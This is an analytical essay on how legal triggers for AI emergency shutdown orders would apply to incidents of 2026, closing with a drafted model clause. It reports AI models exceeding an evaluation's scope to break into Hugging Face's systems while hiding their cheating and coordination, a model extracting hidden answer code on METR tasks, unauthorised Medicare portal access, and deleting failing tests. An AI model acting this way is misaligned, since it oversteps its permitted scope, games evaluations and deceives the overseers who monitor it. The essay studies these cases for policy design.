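The effect on ordinary citizens is harder to measure. In 2009 Gallup found that 30 percent of Americans thought the Fed was doing an excellent or good job, down from 53 percent in 2003 and the lowest score of the nine agencies in the survey. The unpopular rescues may have contributed to the drop, but so may the recession, which was the worst since the 1930s. A more precise trigger might have helped the Fed explain why it had lent to AIG and not to Lehman, though it probably would not have made the AIG loan popular.

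## AI triggers already written, tested on the events of 2026

Congress has not created an emergency power designed for AI. When federal officials wanted to restrict two AI models in June 2026, they used an export law, much as President Trump had used older trade and emergency laws for his tariffs. California and the European Union have laws that define a serious AI incident, but mainly to get companies to report one. The closest American counterpart to the triggers in financial law is a bill that would let an official order a shutdown.

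### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in January.

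Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order after determining "that a covered incident has occurred". The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and can range from suspending one user's access to shutting the system down. There are four kinds of covered incident:

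- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

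None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

Only the second kind contains numbers or requires any harm. The other three can apply before harm occurs, but each still requires an event. The words "has occurred" rule out an order based only on what a system could do. This seems deliberate, since another clause lets the Secretary ask the Attorney General to sue over a violation that "is about to occur".

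The fourth kind is by far the broadest. The bill gives examples, such as a system that disobeys instructions in a context involving critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", but it doesn't define "high-stakes". The word "including" before the examples also means that other cases can count. If a company tells a coding assistant to repair a program, and the assistant deletes the test that the program keeps failing, the assistant has arguably pursued a goal that its operator did not intend. The Secretary could therefore find a covered incident even though nobody was harmed.

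A trigger this broad will produce false alarms. The proportionality requirement limits the damage they can do, and the Secretary "may" act but does not have to. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, told Reason that the government is "far more likely" to use the power in the wrong ways than to stop an intrusion with it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026).

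The numbers matter mostly for accidents. A medical system that miscalculates doses has no goal of its own, so the Secretary could act if it killed 12 patients but not if it killed nine. The numbers also matter for misuse, such as when a criminal uses a model to disable a hospital's computers. The criminal intended that result, but the developer did not. The bill's reference elsewhere to "each operator or user" suggests that an ordinary user is not an operator, so the attack could count once it passed one of the two thresholds.

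The bill does not require the Secretary to find that a shutdown would help, or to compare it with what the company is already doing. The systemic risk exception does require the Treasury Secretary to find that the proposed action would help. An order under the bill could therefore be lawful even if the company had fixed the problem the day before, unless a court held that the order was no longer proportionate.

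The bill also covers a company only if the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means one particular model, a company could release a new model in January and stay outside the law until the following year, because the model had earned nothing the year before. Reading the phrase to mean all the company's large models would close this gap. The Secretary could settle the question by rule, since the bill requires annual updates to the definitions.

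### How a company could fight an order

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The penalty for disobeying is up to $20 million a day.

Under Title II, the government also wins by default, in this case when a judge does not rule in time. The bill is easier on companies in that it does not limit the court to two findings, so judges could presumably review the whole determination, including whether the incident happened. Only the company can seek review under this clause, so a hospital that depended on the model would have to find another legal route. The bill sets no expiration date for an order and no deadline for the Secretary's report to Congress.

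After *Loper Bright*, the court would probably accept the Secretary's reasonable judgment about how dangerous an incident was but decide for itself what "structured testing" means. That definition would determine whether the bill covered the first well-known incident that might have qualified.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's account, as reported in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the models exceeded the intended scope of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and reached test solutions stored in Hugging Face's database. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

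Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents it as a response to this intrusion and to the June restrictions. But the bill's published text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters probably wrote the exclusion for structured testing without knowing that the most prominent incident of the year would begin inside a test. This is an example of what Hart called ignorance of fact.

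The first two clauses are easy to apply. Nothing reported about the intrusion suggests that the models resisted a shutdown instruction, killed anyone or caused $100 million of damage.

The third clause fits better. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the models tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked. The clause covers concealment from a "monitoring or shutdown mechanism", so the Secretary would need evidence that the models were hiding from something OpenAI was using to monitor them. Software that scans a model's activity would qualify, but an employee who reads the records a week later might not.

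Under the fourth clause, the two sides would disagree about the models' goal. In a statement quoted by Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said its evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". Thierer told Reason that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". On this view, OpenAI intended the goal, and only the method went wrong. But OpenAI presumably wanted to measure how well the models could solve its problems, not to have them take solutions from another company. The answer depends on how specifically one describes the goal, and the bill gives no guidance on that. OpenAI intended the models to succeed at the evaluation, but not to get into Hugging Face's database.

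Even if the third or fourth clause fits, the Secretary would have to decide whether a test that escapes its environment is "structured testing". OpenAI would have a good argument from the bill's definitions that it is. Red-teaming must take place "in a controlled environment", but the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which has no such condition. An evaluation with set tasks and a scoring method is structured, and it doesn't obviously stop being structured when something goes wrong.

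The government could reply that the exclusion covers only what happens within a test, and that Hugging Face's servers were never part of one. The exclusion's purpose also supports the government. It is meant to let companies provoke bad behavior in a sealed environment without risking a shutdown order each time they find some. That reason hardly applies once the behavior has reached an outside company that did not agree to take part.

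The government's reading is probably better, but a Secretary who had to act that week could not be sure a court would agree. The Secretary might also need a precise timeline, because the exclusion would still cover concealment before the models left the test environment, but not after.

A company is covered only if it makes "such technology" available to third parties, and OpenAI had not yet offered the unreleased model to anyone. On the narrow reading of "such technology", the Secretary could not order OpenAI to shut that model down, although it was the more capable of the two models.

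### The Medicare portal access

In June 2026, an AI system accessed a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. The bill would treat that access differently depending on what the system was supposed to be doing.

If an authorized user had asked the system to log in to the portal, there would be no covered incident, even if the access alarmed officials. If the system got in without permission while doing another task for a customer, the loss-of-control clause would probably apply. The government counts both health care and government services as critical infrastructure, so the bill's first example fits a Medicare portal better than it fits Hugging Face.

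The access could also have happened while a developer was training a model, which usually means giving it many tasks and rewarding success. The bill excludes testing but does not mention training. Calling training "testing" stretches the word, since training is meant to change the model rather than find out what it does, but a developer would argue that scored tasks are a kind of structured test.

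The numerical clause would help only if the access had been extremely costly, and even then people could dispute the cost, because the drafters specified a total but not how to calculate it. If a system exposed 200,000 patients' records and officials valued the harm at $500 per patient, the damage would be exactly $100 million and the clause would apply. If they valued it at $400, the total would be $80 million, too low for the clause to apply.

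### California and the European Union

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. It doesn't authorize a shutdown. A false alarm would mean an unneeded report from the developer and some time spent by the state. California could therefore have used a sensitive trigger, but most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident is strict.

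SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Harm on that scale is a critical safety incident, and loss of control is one only if it causes death or bodily injury. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) found only one category of incident that does not require confirmed harm, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls.

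That category has a narrower testing exclusion than the Kill Switch Act, covering only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, so unless it was also looking for deception, the exclusion would not cover the models' efforts to hide what they were doing. California's wording therefore works better than the Act's when a test escapes containment. OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law also requires. Assessing that risk would mean forecasting harm against the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

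The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It has no casualty threshold, so a single death is enough. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably not count unless it exposed Europeans' personal data, in which case the developer and the regulator could argue over whether it breached the obligations that protect fundamental rights. Access to an American Medicare portal would have even less connection to European law.

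The act also generally excludes testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". That phrase seems meant for planned trials outside the laboratory. Whether it also covers accidental ones is about as unclear as the phrase in the Kill Switch Act.

The EU uses a separate number to decide which developers have extra duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the developer can try to rebut this. The leading models of 2026 were almost certainly above that threshold before either incident. Crossing it means that a model deserves attention but does not establish that there is an emergency. The trigger for stronger action is much looser, because the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model "where necessary and appropriate".

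### Banning superintelligence and declaring an emergency

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban some AI systems because of what they can do, whether or not anything has gone wrong. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The other is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

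The first definition may already cover products on sale, because leading chatbots arguably match an average adult at a broad range of written tasks, although not a leading specialist in each. The summary doesn't specify which human is the standard, how many tasks make a broad range, or how much work an easy modification can involve. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes the ban as applying to AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions, a considerably higher threshold than matching them in many.

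The second definition is closer to what most people fear, but "undermining" is a low threshold. A system that can write convincing political falsehoods might help to undermine a government without being able to overthrow one. Regulators would also have to show that a system has the capability without seeing anyone use it, and measurements of what AI can do are often unstable.

Vagueness is a bigger problem here than in the Kill Switch Act because of the penalties. Anyone who tried to get around the ban could face 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The Swiss judges in the Credit Suisse case had a similar concern when they said a regulator needs a precise legal basis to take bondholders' property.

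Neither 2026 incident would settle whether a model was superintelligent. The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence of skill in only one domain, hacking. It is more relevant to another part of the bill, which would have a new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the agency had rules in place, and the pause would not require a finding that a particular system was dangerous.

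On December 2, Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency". The speech changed no law, because under the National Emergencies Act only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed. The Sanders bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, but he plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

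The National Emergencies Act does not define "national emergency", so Sanders may have used the words as correctly as any president would. But a senator's use of them has no legal effect under the Act, because only the president can declare an emergency. Hart draws a similar distinction between a player's opinion of the score and the scorer's ruling.

A presidential declaration would not by itself let anyone shut down an AI system. The president must name the other statutes he intends to use, and each has its own conditions. The economic powers invoked for the 2025 tariffs, for example, require a threat that comes largely from abroad. They would apply more readily to a foreign government's attempt to steal a model than to an American model's escape from its American developer.

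### The June restrictions on Fable and Mythos

In a letter on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Officials were worried about a reported jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that could let users find and exploit software weaknesses. Anthropic could not reliably tell users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

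Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is an export regulation, section 744.22(b). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that administers it, officials may require a license when they see an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up serving military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. This trigger is entirely pre-harm because it does not require anyone to have done anything. The regulation does not say how large a risk must be to count as unacceptable.

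Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the letter "standardless" before its text was public. The letter does cite a regulation, but officials seem to have ignored the regulation's most precise part, its list of particular countries, since the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce could plausibly answer that a narrower order would not have worked because a Chinese agency can open an account through a Canadian company, but that argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything sold online.

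The other ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology. In the text printed by FindLaw, these controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection describes a process in which several agencies identify technologies essential to national security, with a period for public comment. The head of the Bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the restrictions had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He was comparing the letter with an ordinary license decision, in which other departments have a formal role. His answer doesn't show that anyone had identified the two models, or AI models in general, through the process in subsection (a). Unless an earlier round of that process had covered them, this trigger was probably not met.

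Both grounds also depend on whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's computers. The Bureau had said in three published opinions that remote use of software is not an export, and in January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. Commerce's best reply is that someone can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers.

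The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Commerce to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. "Unacceptable risk" is vague enough that both sides could be right about the jailbreak and still disagree about whether the risk was unacceptable.

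An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The customer could not just argue, as MetLife had, that the government explained its decision badly, because Congress exempted most decisions under this law from the Administrative Procedure Act. Commerce exempted some trusted partners on June 26 and told Anthropic on June 30 that it no longer needed a license for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), so a court may find little left to decide.

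The Kill Switch Act would not have authorized the June restrictions, although Lieu's office offers it as the remedy for Commerce having to "awkwardly use an export law" in this episode. The bill's trigger requires a covered incident, and none had occurred. The jailbreak showed only what the model could be made to do. The press release describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the trigger contains no such language. The bill does use the phrase "credible risk", but in a passage about the shutdown tools that companies must maintain.

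The table applies each clause to the two incidents. The answers for the Medicare portal assume that the system had no permission to enter it.

| Clause | Hugging Face intrusion | Medicare portal access |
|---|---|---|
| **Kill Switch Act: resisting shutdown** | Not met | Not met, unless the system resisted an order to stop |
| **Kill Switch Act: 10 deaths or $100 million** | Not met | Not met without very large losses |
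| **Kill Switch Act: concealment** | Arguable, because of the exclusion for testing | Met only if the system hid from a monitor outside a test |
| **Kill Switch Act: loss of control** | Arguable, for the same reason and because of the dispute over the goal | Probably met outside a test; arguable in training |
| **SB 53: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion** | Not met | Not met without harm on that scale |
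| **SB 53: deceiving the developer** | Arguable | Met only if the system deceived its developer and raised the risk of catastrophe |
| **EU: serious incident** | Probably not met | Not met |
| **EU: 10^25 operations** | Almost certainly met, whatever the models did | Depends on the model, not the access |
| **Superintelligence ban: either definition** | Arguable for any leading model | Arguable for any leading model |
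| **Export rule: unacceptable risk** | Arguable, but only as evidence of hacking ability | Not met without a link to foreign military intelligence |

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues ran a broader test of this kind before the summer's events. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. The first two are whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the framework covers that field. The third calls for immediate escalation of three dangers, even if no harm has occurred: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and the developer's loss of control over a model. The others are whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether the cross-border harm is irreversible, and whether the incident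 was a near miss.

Five cases came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard":

- **Escalate.** State-backed hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage; users generated sexual deepfakes on a huge scale; people suffered psychological harm from chatbots; Russian military intelligence funded AI-written propaganda; and a linked network planted false stories for chatbots to absorb.
- **Alert.** A platform for AI agents left its database exposed, and a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
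- **Discard.** Police disrupted an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; an army reportedly used AI to choose targets; and a company allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

The coding agent would also be a hard case under the Kill Switch Act. The loss-of-control clause depends on what the developer or operator intended, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on.

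Gomez and colleagues describe four drafting patterns that cause laws to miss incidents. In one, the trigger requires confirmed harm, although the danger comes earlier. California's definition, for example, requires harm, but if someone steals a model's weights, the developer may see the theft and not what the thief does next. The Kill Switch Act mostly avoids this problem because three of its four clauses require no damage, but it does not list the theft of weights by a person.

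A second pattern is to assess each incident separately. At the peak of the deepfake episode, users were generating about 6,700 images an hour, but no single image would have looked like a national problem. SB 53 counts casualties from "a single incident". The Kill Switch Act refers to "conduct" that causes 10 deaths, so an official could perhaps add up deaths from ten separate conversations with the same chatbot. EU rules require financial firms to count computer failures with the same cause together, which is more dependable than relying on a generous reading of "conduct".

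Other triggers use legal terms that developers cannot test against their own data. To find a breach of fundamental rights under the AI Act, a company would first have to list the obligations that protect those rights and work out what a breach of each looks like in its records. The Kill Switch Act's term "high-stakes context" has the same weakness. Precise numbers can also leave gaps. A cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people falls below both of California's thresholds. The EU's rules for financial firms again take a middle course, with several moderate thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

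Finally, most triggers are written for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These cases would meet a trigger for any such harm every week but would never meet a trigger for a sudden disaster. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses. That requires agreed categories and a reliable baseline, which AI developers do not yet have. The estimate also does not show how many of these people would have been unwell without the chatbot.

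The findings are useful for spotting gaps but give little idea of how common those gaps are. The sample is only ten cases, other assessors might have classified some of them differently, and the legal analysis stops in April 2026. The escalation of the deepfakes and the psychological harm also looks inconsistent. Their combined severity was supposedly high enough to escalate them, yet neither reached the required level in any single category under the scale's written descriptions. The assessors seem to have relied on their own sense of the harm's severity.

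They also chose cases that mostly seemed serious already. To estimate a false-alarm rate, someone would have to apply the eight criteria to hundreds of ordinary malfunctions, such as a coding assistant deleting a failing test, and count how many were classified as "escalate".

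## Writing the trigger for an AI emergency finding

Nobody has made such a count, so a drafter cannot say how often a new AI trigger would produce a false alarm. The drafter could borrow wording from banking law that officials and courts have tested, but an AI emergency power would do something quite different from most financial emergency powers.

### How far the financial analogy holds

Financial officials can test an indicator against what happened to banks in the past. GAO followed 569 weak banks to see which ones failed, and Aikman and colleagues compared 42 large banks that got into trouble with 74 that did not. AI has produced incidents but no catastrophe, so officials have no past AI disasters to test an indicator against.

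Officials also know less about an AI developer than about a bank. Banks file accounts every quarter, investors price their shares every day, and supervisors watched withdrawals as they happened in March 2023. Most comparable information about an AI model stays inside the company that built it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR said the approval process had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

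The larger difference is that the Fed's emergency loans and the FDIC's guarantees help their recipients, who rarely sue, while an AI emergency power would mostly restrict a system or shut it down. The developer would lose revenue at once and have a good reason to go to court. A false alarm would also hurt its customers, such as a hospital that uses the model to sort test results. The Kill Switch Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version, when writing rules about shutdown tools. But the bill does not make either of these a condition of an emergency order.

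A shutdown law is therefore better compared to financial powers that take something away, such as those used to place MetLife under Fed supervision and to write off Credit Suisse's bonds. Courts overturned both decisions, although an appeal in the Swiss case is pending. A drafter who copied "unusual and exigent circumstances" into a shutdown law would be using a phrase that has lasted partly because almost nobody with a grievance could challenge it.

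Several lessons from financial emergencies still apply to AI. A shutdown is worth the disruption only if it reduces the harm, so an official should have to compare what would happen with and without it. A numerical threshold works best when it is based on a measure closely tied to the danger. The right amount of evidence depends on how much harm would come from an unnecessary shutdown and from failing to order a necessary one.

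### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which shut its models out of defense work. Anthropic has fought both findings in court.

One statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside Anthropic's designation under that statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), she held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit the definition, and found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*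 (2026) adds that the department had misunderstood how the technology works, and that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the mistake if asked.

The other statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority reasoned that training a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design, whatever the company's motive. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson said in her dissent that Congress had in mind threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into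 its product. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Under the second statute, Hegseth also had to find that removing Claude was necessary, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and that the need was urgent. He made all three findings, and the appeals court accepted them. A careful drafter would probably add similar conditions to an AI emergency law, but a long list of required findings is a weak safeguard if the law describes the threat too broadly. The comparison is imperfect because the government was choosing its own suppliers, and courts may defer to it less when it shuts down a product for everyone.

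### Numbers a drafter might use

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is easy to record, and nervous investors cannot change it. But it doesn't measure what the model can do. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance by Winter and Bullock (2026), shows how quickly such a threshold can become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system. That figure excludes the company's earlier experiments, so the true gap is smaller, but the cutoff would still have missed a leading model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update the number. The Kill Switch Act takes this approach, starting from the same $100 million.

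Compute is more useful as a reason to test a model again. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests whenever effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, doubled. Anthropic required them after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. A false alarm under these rules leads only to another round of testing. A draft ballot measure, the *Colorado Self-Executing AI Regulation Statute*, would bring a regulatory framework into force once automated infrastructure in the state crossed set thresholds, with no further vote by legislators. Voters would know in advance what they were approving, but automated infrastructure can spread through a state without any emergency, and a dangerous model can run somewhere else.

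Thresholds based on deaths or dollar losses track harm much more closely, so they would cause few false alarms. But they are met late, as a threshold based on a bank's capital ratio is, and officials cannot use them against a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests, come earlier. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Methods for measuring how much AI helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons are also unsettled. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared developers' safety frameworks in 2025, only xAI's specified which benchmarks the company would use, and xAI had not decided which scores would lead to which action.

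Time horizon is perhaps the most intuitive measure. METR gives a model software tasks, measures each task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. A legislature might decide that a model warrants emergency attention once it can complete a 40-hour task, equal to a person's working week, on its own.

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show what could go wrong. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended heavily on how it scored such attempts.

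| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As failure (its standard method)** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| **Left out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| **As success** | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Yes |

The lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. The evaluators applied something like a standard and treated their own number as weak evidence. A law with a firm 40-hour threshold would have required them to say whether the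 model crossed it, which they were not willing to do.

Congress could write the scoring method into the law, but then the parties would argue about what counts as cheating. METR's standard method also lowers a model's measured ability the more often it cheats, even though a regulator would worry about a model that is good at finding hidden files. A threshold based on that score could treat a model that cheats as safer than an equally able one that doesn't.

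### A model clause

The clause below is the author's illustration, not a published proposal. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system, but only if the Secretary makes all of the first six findings.

> **1. What is threatened.** An AI system, or someone who misuses or steals it, threatens human life, critical infrastructure or the developer's control of the system. A developer's public statements and the limits it openly places on a system's use are not evidence of a threat.

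The second sentence is a response to the Anthropic rulings. Without it, an official could say that a model trained to refuse military tasks threatens soldiers' lives. The sentence does not protect a company that hides such limits from its customers.

> **2. Severity.** The harm would kill or seriously injure many people, cut off an essential service to a large population, or be both serious and irreversible.

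"Many" and "large" are deliberately vague in degree because officials will have to weigh the number of victims against the other findings. The last phrase covers cases like the theft of a model's weights. Once a thief has a working copy, shutting down the original does not disable the copy.

> **3. Likelihood.** Specific evidence about the system shows a substantial risk of that harm, even if the harm is less likely than not.

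This is looser than the "would" in the systemic risk exception and closer to the Japanese clause. The risk needed to justify an order depends on how long the order lasts. Suppose a model could cause $50 billion of damage and shutting it down would halve the chance of that happening. If the shutdown costs the developer and its users $200 million a day, a 14-day order costs $2.8 billion and is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above about 11 percent. A 90-day order costs $18 billion, and the chance would have to be above 72 percent. Officials can therefore act on fairly weak evidence if the order is short, but they need much better evidence to extend it.

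> **4. Ordinary powers.** The developer's own measures and the government's ordinary powers would not reduce the risk enough in time.

The Kill Switch Act has no such comparison. Here the Secretary would have to ask what the company was doing before she made the finding.

> **5. Urgency.** Much of the risk falls within the next 30 days.

Counting only the risk of harm within a short period, such as a month, keeps slow problems out of emergency law. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years is less than 0.1 percent in any one month. Such a risk may well deserve legislation, but Congress has time to pass it. The drawback is that officials may have little idea when a harm will happen, especially if it depends on what a criminal decides to do.

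> **6. Benefit.** The order would substantially reduce the risk, and the reduction would justify the harm to users and others.

"Substantially" is stricter than "mitigate," the word used in the systemic risk exception. The Secretary would also have to count the harm to the hospital that loses its software, and might avoid much of that harm by leaving an earlier version running.

> **7. Presumptions.** The Secretary must presume a substantial risk, unless the evidence shows otherwise, if:
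>
> (a) in the past 30 days the system entered an outside computer network without permission, whether or not its developer was testing it;
>
> (b) in the past 90 days the same fault killed or seriously injured at least 50 people, and at least twice as many as in the 90 days before; or
>
> (c) two independent evaluators place the system above a capability level she has set by rule, under every scoring method they consider reasonable.
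>
> If only some of those methods place it above that level, she must review the system within 14 days.

The presumptions apply only to likelihood, so the Secretary must still make the other five findings. Officials can check whether an intrusion occurred almost as easily as they can check a number. GPT-5.6 Sol would have exceeded a 40-hour level under two of METR's three methods. If two evaluators had reported that split and considered all three methods reasonable, it would have led to a review but not a presumption. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly recommends requiring staff to report a capability well before it is dangerous enough to stop work. Her proposal is for a government-run AI project, but the reasoning also applies to private developers.

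The legal research group LawAI (2026) published a sample trigger that also combines an official's decision with numbers, though for an ordinary regulation rather than an emergency power. A hypothetical ban on exporting risky AI models would take effect once the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could identify the models the ban covered. The tool's false positive and false negative rates would each have to be 1 percent or less, and a check could cost no more than $10,000.

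A tool with those error rates could still be wrong about most of the models it flags. If 10 out of 10,000 models were covered, it would find about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others, so only about 9 percent of the flagged models would be covered. LawAI also concedes that its sample does not require the Secretary to make the determination, so an administration opposed to the law could delay it indefinitely. The next paragraph of the model clause is meant to close that gap.

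> **8. Decision.** The Secretary may act only if two-thirds of the sitting members of a technical board recommend it in writing. If the board cannot meet in time, she may act alone for 72 hours. When a presumption arises, she must decide within 72 hours and publish her reasons if she declines to act.

The board's members would need fixed terms, since a Secretary who could dismiss them could also get the recommendation she wanted. The board would also need to hear about problems quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

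> **9. Reasons.** Within 24 hours of an order, the Secretary must give the developer and Congress the evidence for each finding, her estimate of the likelihood, and any dissent. The developer may reply, and the Secretary must answer.

The estimate can be a range, such as 5 to 20 percent. A reader would still learn more from it than from the FDIC's memorandum of March 2023, which moved between "could" and "almost surely". The developer's right to reply is meant to address mistakes like the one Judge Lin found. If some of the evidence is secret, the developer would need a version it could see.

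> **10. Expiry and review.** An order expires after 14 days. The Secretary may renew it by making new findings, but orders may not last more than 90 days in total without an act of Congress. The developer, or a customer who loses access, may ask a federal appeals court to review any finding and to consider whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

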